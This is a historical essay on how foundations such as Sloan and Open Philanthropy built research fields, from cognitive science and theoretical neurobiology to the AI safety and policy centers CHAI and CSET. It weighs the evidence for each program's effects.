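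In SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compares what the participants published before and after taking part. Nearly half, counting the staff, noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, for instance, had worked on the statistics of learning and measurement, and by 1961 was running a project that simulated elections and systems of belief. The other half mostly went on as before, with a better understanding of computers. Heyck admits that some would have changed anyway, since they had been interested enough to apply. Still, this is good evidence by the standards of the subject, because it covers everyone who took part rather than a few successes.

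Heyck also gives the institute part of the credit for the spread of modeling across the social sciences. Before 1950, fewer than 7 percent of the articles sampled from leading social science journals even used the word "model." By 1960, about 25 percent did some modeling. A course for 20 people can't explain much of that increase, and Ford's mathematics workshops had been running since 1953. The differences between disciplines are also evidence against Heyck's claim. Simon, Newell and Miller particularly wanted to change psychology, but only 18 percent of the articles in *Psychological Review* used models in 1960, compared with 48 percent in the main political science journal. Psychology caught up only during the 1970s.

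The institute probably mattered more for the people it brought together. Miller, Simon and two others from the three-week course later helped persuade the National Institute of Mental Health, a much richer funder, to pay for computers in psychological research.

In 1960 Miller and the psychologist Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard. Bruner's group already called itself the Cognition Project, and Miller recalled that they "simply changed it from a project to a center." The Carnegie Corporation funded it, and Harvard's dean, McGeorge Bundy, who later ran the Ford Foundation, found them space. The center's visitors and students included Chomsky, a pediatrician, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan.

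At first the center's members borrowed each other's methods. Chomsky had proposed that speakers form a sentence's final structure by applying "transformations" to a deeper one, and Miller tested whether these took mental effort. In 1962 he found that people had more trouble processing and remembering sentences with more transformations. Later experiments gave mixed results, but a psychologist could hardly have thought of the test without a linguist's theory. This exchange faded after several years. *Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) describes how the center's researchers came to work in parallel, each using methods that were by then established. The center closed in 1972. Miller considered it a success because its young members became important psychologists. He may well be right, but that was a success for psychology more than for a joint science of the mind.

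### How Sloan chose the subject

Sloan had just finished a neuroscience program, which Miller calls highly successful, when two of the foundation's vice presidents, Steve White and Al Singer, began looking for a follow-up that would connect the study of the brain with the study of the mind. They named the field "cognitive science," a term that had appeared in two books in 1975, and set up a special program to explore it. Ford had also adopted a phrase that a few scholars were already using, but the people using "cognitive science" were already doing the research together.

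Sloan might easily have funded AI instead of cognitive science. Miller learned of the foundation's interest in 1977 from Kenneth Klivington, a Sloan staff member. As Miller remembered it, Klivington had been talking to Minsky and others at MIT and was thinking of recommending an investment in AI. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that MIT would spend the money on computers and that AI was only part of a larger movement. Critics had been saying that Sloan was becoming part of MIT's endowment, so the foundation welcomed the advice to spread its grants more widely.

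This is Miller's own account, written 25 years later, and in it he is the person who changed the foundation's mind. He had an interest in the outcome and happened to offer Sloan a way out of an embarrassment, and he doesn't claim to have won on the merits. But his argument about computers was also quite good. The military and industry already supported a lot of computing research, while a linguist who wanted to work with a psychologist had fewer places to ask for money. A grant probably made more difference to that kind of work than one of the same size would have made to an AI laboratory.

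### The 1978 report

Miller told Sloan that cognitive science involved at least six disciplines. He considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral. The foundation assembled a committee from these fields to report on the state of cognitive science and recommend what to do.

The committee met once, in Kansas City. The members found that each knew one field well and had heard of two or three interesting results in the others. After some hours of discussion, they became unwilling to judge work outside their own disciplines. So each member summarized his or her own field, and Miller and two other editors, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker, "patched together" the result.

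The report had one diagram, a hexagon with a discipline at each corner. The editors drew a line between two disciplines if a well-defined area of research already used the tools of both. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, for example, and studies of the brain's evolution joined anthropology to neuroscience. The editors found such areas for 11 of the 15 possible pairs.

The hexagon was a useful map of existing work, and Miller later thought that respectable research could be found for all 15 pairs of disciplines, but it was a weak argument for a new science. Two disciplines can work together productively without sharing a problem with the other four, and the diagram did not identify any question that needed all six. Skeptics suspected that the disciplines had joined forces mainly to get a grant. This suspicion was hard to answer because the committee's members would not assess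 each other's fields. As a result, the report could not easily rank the problems or leave anything out, and readers who thought their own approach was the important one would have found little support in it. Weaver had avoided this difficulty by spending years learning whose judgment to trust in each science, whereas Sloan's committee met only once.

A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it, although it remained unpublished.

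### Where the grants went

Sloan then gave money to several universities on condition that they use it to improve communication between disciplines. Miller gives no figures, and Stillings (1993), in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, writes only that the foundation made large grants to establish research centers, so it is hard to say whether Sloan got more for its money than Ford had.

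The condition dealt with one of the problems at Yale in the 1930s, where departments had absorbed Rockefeller's money. But a university could easily meet the condition by holding seminars and symposia between disciplines, without creating any permanent jobs. These events flourished for several years, and Miller thought they made many scholars familiar with other fields and more tolerant of them.

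One result of the grant to the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) was a 1979 conference at La Jolla, which became the first annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society (Abrahamsen and Bechtel, *History and core themes*). The next year the society took over the journal *Cognitive Science*. Sloan also helped pay for the society's 1981 conference at Berkeley. Its proceedings (Cognitive Science Society (1981)) open with an address by Robert Abelson, the psychologist who had changed direction after the 1958 summer school.

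UCSD also hosted a smaller meeting on artificial neural networks in June 1979. These are networks of simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells, that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Most researchers had given up on them around 1970. Two visiting scholars, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson, organized the meeting, which Abrahamsen and Bechtel consider the turning point in the method's revival. If Sloan's support for the campus helped bring such visitors there, that may have been the program's most important effect, though nobody had planned it. It would also have been an awkward success, because neural networks challenged the idea that then united cognitive science.

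One of Sloan's smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school. According to Miller, it let him start what became cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain carries out mental tasks. Sloan's vice presidents had originally wanted to connect brain and mind, and this field came closer to that aim than much of the work on language and computer models.

### What remained

Miller regretted that Sloan "did not follow up this initiative." The society, the journal and the name survived. But the journal had begun in 1977, before the committee wrote its report, and the University of Chicago and Hampshire College had formal programs in cognitive science from about 1970. Sloan joined a movement that was already organizing itself, and probably made the society, the centers and the conferences happen sooner and on a larger scale.

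The number of teaching programs grew for decades afterwards. Sloan had paid for three conferences on education in the subject, and by 1993 Stillings listed more than 40 undergraduate programs in the United States. Most of these belonged jointly to several departments. Only a few universities, including Brown, MIT and UCSD, had created a department of cognitive science. By 2007, more than 60 universities in North America and Europe had programs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science*.

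A joint program depends on departments that have their own interests. Stillings's report from a National Science Foundation workshop describes how departments feared losing students, space and new posts to cognitive science. Some professors worried that helping to start a program would hurt their chances of tenure. The programs relied heavily on existing departmental courses and struggled to get new appointments. Participants concluded that the field needed another round of money from government and foundations. More than ten years after Sloan's first grants, then, nobody had fully replaced it as a funder of work linking the disciplines.

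The part of the field closest to the brain did much better. In 1989 the McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts committed $12 million, roughly $32 million today, to cognitive neuroscience. Pennisi's *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* reported that more than a dozen universities competed for six grants of $1.2 million over three years. One went to a group of La Jolla institutions for a center on perception, language and memory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center*. These donors partly succeeded Sloan as funders, but they supported only one side of its hexagon.

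### One science or several

Collaboration was already narrow in the first volume of *Cognitive Science*. Abrahamsen and Bechtel counted eight articles by authors in computer science, six by authors in psychology and one that combined the two. Most articles were about computer models. No author belonged to a department in the other four disciplines on Sloan's list.

More than forty years later, Núñez and colleagues, in *What happened to cognitive science?* (2019), examined whether the disciplines had come together, using two indicators drawn from publications and citations and two from institutions. All four indicated that they had not. In the literature, psychology had largely absorbed the field, and universities showed a "striking lack of curricular consensus." Núñez and colleagues concluded that the original program never became a coherent interdisciplinary science.

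This is probably fair about the ambition to build a single science, but it may underrate the links between individual disciplines. A linguist and a psychologist who work together can publish in a psycholinguistics journal, and a neuroscientist who studies memory can publish in a neuroscience journal. Their work would then count for little in a study of cognitive science, even if nobody would have done it without the cognitive movement. Miller came to prefer the plural, "the cognitive sciences," although the dream of a unified science still appealed to him. Sloan's grants suited the plural better, because their condition about communication encouraged researchers to talk to each other but didn't give anyone the task of building a common theory.

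Most cognitive scientists in the 1970s shared something like a common theory, that a mind, like a digital computer, works by applying rules to symbols. Psychologists could look for the rules in experiments, linguists in grammar and computer scientists in programs. Then neural networks provided a rival account, brain imaging drew researchers toward neuroscience, and others began to stress how much thinking depends on its surroundings. By 1993 Stillings was reporting that teachers trained before these changes had to adjust and that academic programs differed on the core of the subject. A richer or more patient foundation could have kept more centers open through this period, but it could not have stopped some researchers from doubting the old theory.

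### Programs with an end date

In 1994 Sloan tried a narrower way of joining disciplines, establishing centers for theoretical neurobiology at Brandeis, Caltech, New York University, the Salk Institute and the University of California, San Francisco. Physicists commonly divide their work between theorists and experimenters, but neuroscience had few theorists. The centers placed people trained in physics, mathematics and computer science in experimental brain laboratories, where they learned what the experimenters wanted to know and looked for problems their training could help with.

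The Swartz Foundation joined as co-sponsor in 2000. Its *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* describes a four-day meeting each summer, hosted by the five centers in turn, and reports that former fellows were finding jobs in many neuroscience departments. This is the sponsor's own account, and it doesn't give the number of jobs. But as with Ford's area fellowships, existing departments can hire the fellows. The design also requires much less of people than the hexagon did, because a physicist has to learn only one new subject and is surrounded by people who know it.

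Sloan's timing was also better this time. It brought in a second patron while it was still funding the centers, so they had a sponsor who knew them. The Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* (2004) lists only one new grant under theoretical neurobiology, $16,000 for a workshop. Earlier grants may still have been running, so this doesn't prove that Sloan had left the field.

The same report describes a program with a planned end date, the Census of Marine Life. Researchers in many countries were to do most of the fieldwork between 2005 and 2008 and publish the census in 2010. The project's database already held 3 million records of marine species. Partners around the world had raised about $15 million for the database, and the project's leaders planned for government agencies to be maintaining it by 2010. A plan like this forces a funder to look for successors early. It suits a census, which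 people can complete, better than an open question such as how the mind works.

Another program began that year with $2.5 million for the geneticist Craig Venter's center, which planned to sequence the DNA of microbes in New York City's air, sampled inside a tall building and on its roof. Biologists knew very little about such microbes because more than 90 percent of them won't grow in a laboratory. Sloan hoped the research might also help protect people against biological attacks. The program grew into an attempt to found a field, the microbiology of the built environment, which would bring together microbiologists and the engineers who study buildings. It lasted 15 years and cost $51 million, some of which supported people whose job was to connect the researchers. *microBEnet* (Bik, Coil and Eisen, 2014) describes an online network set up to help launch the field.

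### Measuring a research community

In *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding* (2019), Daniel Hicks, David Coil and two colleagues then tried to measure whether a community had formed. Their study is more rigorous than the lists of prizewinners that Rockefeller's admirers relied on, because it has a comparison group.

They started with 307 publications that the program had funded. Their funded group consisted of people who had written at least two of these, or one if they also published heavily in the same journals. For comparison, they took 698 of the most prolific other authors in those journals. They collected both groups' papers from 1999 onward, more than 85,000 in all, and linked any two people in the same group who had written a paper together. They then calculated how closely connected each group was in each year.

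| Measure | Funded researchers | Comparison researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters with no links between them | Fewer than 5 by the end | 15–20 |
| Share of all possible pairs who had written together (density) | About 10% from 2012 | Below about 2.5% |
| How often two coauthors of the same person had also written together (transitivity) | Nearly 90% at its peak in 2012 | Around 50% by 2018 |

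Both groups became more connected over time, but the funded researchers did so faster and more completely. The result held when Hicks and colleagues randomly rearranged 5 percent of the links to simulate errors in the data, and when they left out everyone with fewer than 50 papers.

Differences in group size explain a good part of the gap in density, though not all of it. In a group of 400, a density of 10 percent means that each person has about 40 coauthors in the group. If each person in a group of 698 also had 40 coauthors there, the density would be only 5.7 percent, because each person has more potential coauthors.

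The choice of groups is a more serious problem. People entered the funded group by writing papers for the same program, often with each other. A single paper with 30 qualifying authors would create 435 links. The comparison researchers only had to publish a lot in the same journals, and they included some neuroscientists and journalists with no connection to the subject. Even if Sloan had changed nobody's behavior, the funded group would probably have looked more closely connected. A fairer comparison would use the same rule to select authors from about 300 papers on another new topic that had no special program behind it.

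The dates are also puzzling. Allowing for the delay between research and publication, Hicks and colleagues conclude that the community came together around 2008 to 2010, but the number of new research grants began to rise quickly only in 2011. Perhaps the early grants were mostly responsible for bringing the community together, in which case Sloan could have spent much less. Or cheaper DNA sequencing may have been drawing these researchers together anyway.

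The evaluators also had ties to the program. Two of the four, Coil and Jonathan Eisen, had helped build the online network and write about it, and their university had received seven of the program's grants. The evaluators published their data and methods, so others can check the calculations.

They also tried to find out whether microbiologists were now working with building scientists, which was the point of the program. They asked 80 funded researchers how they divided their time between the two fields, and 30 replied. Neither the subjects of the researchers' papers nor the words in their abstracts matched these answers well enough to classify everyone else, so the team dropped the question. In their network, a microbiologist's first paper with an engineer therefore counts the same as a paper by two microbiologists.

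## Open Philanthropy and the first AI centers, 2015–2023

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors did. It had grown out of GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and most of its money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its staff read about earlier foundations before settling on their main causes. They published what they learned, so readers can compare those lessons with the grants they made.

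### A hundred successes and no failures

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, wanted a broad view of what philanthropy had achieved. He found few histories that examined whether particular grants had worked, so he relied on a casebook that presented 100 foundation initiatives since 1900 as among the best. *Philanthropy's success stories* (Karnofsky 2012) lists the 14 he found most impressive. Nine of the 14 dated from before 1950, compared with only about 22 of the full 100. He suspected that doing good had become more crowded. American governments spent 0.26 percent of national income on health in 1902 and 7.06 percent in 2009, which left fewer obvious gaps for a foundation to fill. Warren Weaver had cut back his project grants in biology for much the same reason.

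Karnofsky was surprised by how often foundations had persuaded universities to change what they taught, though the long-run effects were usually unclear. He also noticed that the successful funders had picked important, neglected problems but seldom seemed to have clever strategies. He guessed that the choice of sector is a funder's most important decision.

He had limited trust in the casebook because it left out failures and dissenting opinions and, he thought, too readily credited foundations with changes that had many causes, such as slower population growth. These omissions most weaken his guess about sectors, because a collection of successes can't show how they differed from failures in the same sector. Ford's behavioral sciences program, for instance, included both Berkeley's long-unspent grant and the more useful mathematics workshops.

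In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) then drew on history to argue for taking large risks. He noted that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. If a few enormous successes account for most of what philanthropy achieves, a funder should be willing to back many failures to get one such success. His examples included Rockefeller's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the "Green Revolution" that raised harvests in developing countries, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

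This argument depends on the success rate, which the casebook could not provide. If the real chance in Karnofsky's example were 1 percent, the risky grant would prevent 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe one. He acknowledged that people may remember only the projects that worked, but answered that he had not drawn his examples from a huge number of candidates. That helps a little, but a funder still can't tell from a few cases whether to expect one success in ten grants or one in a hundred.

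Open Philanthropy also commissioned nine new historical case studies, most of them about policy, such as health care for homeless people, drug safety law and same-sex marriage. The historian Paul Rubinson wrote one on nuclear nonproliferation and another, with the Urban Institute, on the Pugwash conferences that Paul Doty had attended. Open Philanthropy's main source on the growth of academic fields was a member of its own staff.

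### Eight fields, chosen for their likeness to AI safety

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, gathered candidate fields from Open Philanthropy's earlier reading, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose among them mostly by how closely they resembled mid-2016 research on the risks of advanced AI and whether good sources existed. He wrote up bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy.

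The eight do not include molecular biology, the behavioral sciences, area studies or cognitive science. Rockefeller and Ford appear only as early funders of bioethics and of liberal legal organizations. Choosing cases that resembled AI risk made sense for someone who wanted usable advice, but it left out Ford's behavioral sciences program, which might have been the most useful warning. Bioethics was the only field Muehlhauser examined fairly thoroughly, and he cautioned that his impressions of the others were even more likely to be wrong.

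American doctors had long handled medical ethics themselves. In the 1960s, heart transplants and other new techniques raised ethical questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, raised more of these questions. Theologians and philosophers took them up full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for their first major institute, the Hastings Center, which organized workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

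When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists and their textbooks were ready. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 percent of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984. Muehlhauser estimates that building the field cost funders $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, or about $75 million to $150 million today, converting from 1973 prices. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, but he isn't sure.

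Muehlhauser quotes a history by Baker whose comparison with Europe suggests that the doctors' neglect mattered a great deal. European medicine faced the same new techniques, but its professional bodies had kept their authority over ethics. The Dutch medical association, for example, negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a part in any major decision. The American funders supported the usual workshops, centers and fellowships, and Muehlhauser thinks they "got lucky" in how much difference these made.

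His examples of slow growth are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonicists freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them, but companies froze only about 250 people from the 1960s to around 2015. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom.

The advocates' early publicity and their disdain for established scientists seem to have provoked a backlash from those scientists. According to a cryonicist's account, specialists in low-temperature biology called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. When the American government set up a national nanotechnology program, it largely excluded Drexler and favored more feasible work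 in chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser cautions that the cryonicist may be biased, and that both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims are doubtful.

Bioethicists and cryonicists both annoyed an established profession, but bioethicists succeeded because doctors had neglected their subject and judges and legislators wanted someone to work on it. Cryonicists had no similar demand for their work, and they needed the goodwill of the scientists they had insulted. A funder of AI safety in 2016 had reason to worry about ending up like the cryonicists, because machine learning researchers were the people best able to do the research, and warnings about dangerous AI could easily sound to them like an attack on their work.

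Muehlhauser's two main conclusions were modest. The obvious methods of building a field often work, but fields differ enormously in who funds them, how actively the funders steer, and how much outside events contribute to their growth. The second conclusion limits the first, since a workshop or center that works when events are favorable may do little at another time.

### Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley

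In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 (just under $8 million in today's money) over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It cited Muehlhauser's unfinished investigation as one reason, writing that new academic centers were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts to build new fields."

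The director, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy believed he was more focused on the dangers of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish safety research as a normal part of AI and machine learning. This was nearly the opposite of the cryonicists' approach, whether or not anyone had cryonics in mind.

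The idea for the center seems to have come out of conversations between Open Philanthropy and Russell. They had discussed a grant for his work several times, and they began to plan a center after Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority for 2016. Russell would not have announced one without substantial new money. This was active grantmaking, though it expanded work that Russell already wanted to do.

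The grant funded research and efforts to make the subject easier to enter. One line of work was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what people want by observing what they do, instead of pursuing a goal a programmer has written down. This is difficult because people are inconsistent and often care about things they can't define precisely, such as health.

Ford's 1950 grant to the same university had no leader or plan behind it, while Open Philanthropy's had a professor, seven named collaborators and a budget. Russell expected to spend $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so a grant averaging $1.1 million a year could start the center but not pay for all of it. He had about $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and was applying to the National Science Foundation for more. Unlike Ford's officers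 in 1950, Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast it could later check. It gave a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records a second grant, of $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a third, of $11,955,246 over another five years. The three grants total $17.7 million.

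### Jason Matheny's think tank at Georgetown

The second center cost far more and had a different audience. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years (about $72 million today) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET was to give American policymakers technical advice, starting with AI and national security. Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member, investigated the grant.

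Jason Matheny, the center's first director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled that in government he had made high-stakes decisions about new technology with too little data, and said he wanted to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked. He chose Georgetown partly for its school of foreign service and its many graduates in government. The center's offices would be next to the Capitol.

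Helen Toner, a founding member of CSET's staff, had worked at Open Philanthropy and was living in Beijing when she heard about the job. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), she said the obvious model was the RAND Corporation in the early Cold War, when its researchers worked out how nuclear weapons changed strategy. CSET would do research and train people to understand both machine learning and government.

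It is less clear who first proposed CSET. In *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Jordan Schneider, who hosts a podcast on China and technology, argued that it exists only because of Matheny, since the funders had ignored the security risks of China's AI until someone they trusted persuaded them. Toner neither disputed nor confirmed this. Open Philanthropy was at least ready for such a proposal. It had been surprised to learn from its history project how often funders had led the creation of successful nonprofits, and it had concluded that helping a young field could be worthwhile even with no political opening in sight.

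Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* also lists the risks that useful advice might not yet be possible and that the center might attract regulation too early. If Matheny left, the funder "would need to reconsider" its support. He did leave, and Statecraft reports that he worked in the Biden White House and now runs RAND. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, when Dewey Murdick, the center's first head of data science, was in charge. The August grant provided about $13 million a year, up from $11 million under the original grant. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported the August grant as $42 million and the center's total funding as over $100 million.

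In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, published the year before those grants, Muehlhauser explained why Open Philanthropy funded AI governance. He began with the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, when it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a report by Ashton Carter and others on the danger. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then wrote a law creating a program to help the former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

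Carter worked at the Harvard center that Ford had started. Muehlhauser credits the two foundations that paid for the report, but someone also had to fund the years Carter, a physicist, spent learning enough about arms control to write it. Muehlhauser uses the story of the report only as an example of how much technology governance can achieve, and does not suggest that AI resembles nuclear weapons.

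He funded people and institutions because he was uncertain about policy. Stricter regulation of AI in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might help countries with lower standards take the lead. When a funder can't tell whether a policy would do good or harm, it is more attractive to fund research on the question than to fund a campaign.

### How close the likeness is

The table compares the two centers with the older programs.

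| Feature | Rockefeller, Ford and Sloan | Berkeley and Georgetown | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a leader first | Ford did so for arms control at Harvard, but not for behavioral science at Berkeley | Russell and Matheny were central to the grants | Close |
| Borrowing a university's standing | Ford put its arms control centers in well-known universities | Both centers sit inside well-known universities | Close |
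| Training people | Ford paid for area studies and arms control fellows | Both train students and young researchers | Close |
| Naming the subject | Ford and Sloan promoted one name for each field | Neither center took its name from the funder's terms | Absent |
| One dominant funder | Ford paid for most of its own program | Open Philanthropy dominates at Georgetown, less so at Berkeley | Close at Georgetown, loose at Berkeley |
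| Complaints that the funder has a line | Critics objected to a preferred method | Critics worry about a preferred set of risks, and about social ties | Loose |
| Endowment | Ford endowed centers at Stanford, Harvard and Cornell | Both live on grants for fixed terms | Absent |

The closest precedent for Georgetown's first grant is Ford's first arms control grant to Harvard. Both depended on a leader the funder trusted, but Georgetown's grant was about three times as large after inflation. Georgetown had also housed the Kennedy Foundation's bioethics institute since 1971, so it had experience of what an outside donor could achieve in a new subject.

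Open Philanthropy could have promoted its own terms. It called its program "potential risks from advanced AI," and in 2016 it introduced "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By Muehlhauser's account, relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. A center named after it would probably have attracted fewer senior officials than one named after security and technology. The broader name had a drawback for the funder, because it didn't oblige the center to keep working on AI. As early as 2019, Toner said the center could turn to another technology if AI lost its relevance.

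The lack of endowments matters more than the names. Once Ford had endowed the center at Stanford, Ralph Tyler could run it as he liked, and Bernard Berelson could only complain. The centers at Berkeley and Georgetown have to ask Open Philanthropy for more money every few years. Open Philanthropy can therefore stop funding a center that is no longer useful, but each director also has a reason to consider what Open Philanthropy would like.

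### One funder and its circle

Schneider, in *CSET*, raised this worry with Murdick in 2022. Other Washington think tanks collect money from many donors, whereas Open Philanthropy supplied most of CSET's. Murdick replied that a firewall kept the funder from controlling what CSET published or reviewing whom it hired. He added that CSET took no money from governments or companies, so its researchers could be frank about both. Schneider remained doubtful because he thought having a single person write the check was bound to make a difference.

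He also saw the advantage of having one large donor. A think tank that needs checks of $100,000 to $500,000 from many donors has trouble paying for unusual or slow research. CSET let one researcher, Saif Khan, spend years studying the machines that make computer chips, a subject that Murdick admitted bores policymakers. The center's other donors could not have replaced Open Philanthropy. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2 percent of what Open Philanthropy had been giving annually.

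A firewall between a funder and a center's reports doesn't cover the choice of people. Open Philanthropy picked Matheny partly because he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Toner came from its staff and is now the center's executive director, according to Georgetown University's *Helen Toner*. Many of Open Philanthropy's employees, including Karnofsky, belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. In his 2016 essay, Karnofsky admitted that his friends and people he lived with were among those advising the organization or seeking its money.

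Karnofsky thought that a funder looking for rare hits would lose too much by excluding such people, because they share its unusual views. He proposed instead that staff disclose their connections, look for the best opposing arguments and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. These safeguards are sensible, but the same small group administers them. None is as uncomfortable as Raymond Fosdick's choice of a known critic, Simon Flexner, to lead the review of Weaver's program.

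Two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later answered the charge that it imposes its opinions. They wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that they deliberately fund people who disagree with them and with each other. Their best example is a pair of papers, both by groups Open Philanthropy had funded, on whether language models could help someone make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had also run an essay contest on AI risk and given the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking.

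This is good evidence that a grantee can reach an unwelcome answer. It is weaker evidence about who chooses the question, because both papers were about catastrophe, and Berger and Oehlsen openly concentrate on the worst risks. A researcher who thinks the main problem with AI is smaller and more ordinary has less to gain from them. Fosdick made the same point in 1934 about a foundation that announces an interest in astronomy.

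CSET's record suggests that its readers influenced it at least as much as its funder did. In the 2019 grant announcement, Open Philanthropy worried that officials were too preoccupied with technological superiority, and that a single-minded pursuit of it could make AI more dangerous. Yet much of CSET's early work was about competition with China because, Toner explained, policymakers kept asking about it. In 2025 she told Schneider that most of her team was not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AI as capable as people is coming soon). The center had done a lot of work on how AI systems improve and how to test them, but it was only then hiring someone to work on the most advanced systems. A funder that imposed its views on the center would have insisted on that hire much earlier.

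### What the two centers had produced by 2026

CHAI's clearest product is the researchers it trained. CHAI (2021) announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell had become an assistant professor at MIT and that Karthika Mohan would become one at Oregon State University. Others were going to Google and Cruise, a driverless car company. Like Ford's area specialists, the two professors went to universities that already employed people in their discipline, so nobody had to create a department of AI safety for them.

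Hadfield-Menell was already writing papers with Russell in 2016, the year the center opened. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* lists one of their papers from that year and another from May 2017, "Should Robots be Obedient?", on whether a machine should follow orders from people who make mistakes. He might well have had a similar career without the center. The center's effect would be easier to see among students who arrived later and had planned to work on something else.

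The center has also lasted. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) describes it as part of Berkeley's main AI laboratory, with a number of independent donors. It held its first annual workshop in May 2017, and CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) describes an event with about 250 invited researchers, practitioners and policymakers. A busy workshop shows that a community exists but is little evidence about the research, because Sloan's conferences on cognitive science also flourished while the funding lasted.

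CSET published over 120 reports in its first three years or so, and more than 70 Georgetown students worked on them as research assistants, Murdick told The Hoya. The center has also translated more than 100 Chinese policy documents. Its Map of Science groups about 240 million research articles by the problem they address, so an official can see, for example, which areas of AI research are growing fastest or attracting military money. According to CSET's *Our Research*, the staff have since improved the map, updated a guide to the chip supply chain and released a tool that shows where people are learning AI and cybersecurity skills and where employers want them.

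One recent study examined 2,800 of the Chinese military's AI contracts. The largest went to state-owned companies, but most went to private firms and universities outside the traditional defense industry. Toner's best example of a direct effect on policy was a short explainer. Staff at a government agency told CSET that it had influenced which AI terms they chose for an important document. She also said that officials liked being able to share CSET's work with a link, because their own reports were often classified.

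Larger claims are harder to assess. Schneider credited CSET with transforming the debate over limits on chip exports to China. Before most of Washington was interested, Khan had identified manufacturing equipment as a point where democratic countries could slow China down. But rivalry with China was already the main concern of the American security establishment, as Toner pointed out, and AI was only one part of it. Officials would probably have looked for ways to restrict chips even without CSET. CSET may have shown them sooner where to look, roughly the kind of head start that Rockefeller and Carnegie gave Russian studies.

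Toner and her colleagues had also hoped that other think tanks would copy them. By 2025 she could point to RAND's large effort on technology and security, and to more translation and data work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But RAND had been CSET's model, and Matheny, who now ran RAND, may have brought some of CSET's approach with him.

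## Where the comparison fails: AI companies, new donors and speed, 2023–2026

Open Philanthropy studied the older foundations when few other donors cared about AI safety. By 2026, many more such donors were about to appear, and writers were recommending the same precedents to them.

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published *The third wave of American philanthropy* in May 2026. TNW reports that she estimated the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and the founders and employees of its rival Anthropic together held about $370 billion for charity. If they gave away 10 percent a year, they would give $37 billion annually, almost a hundred times what the Rockefeller Foundation paid out in 1933, adjusted for inflation.

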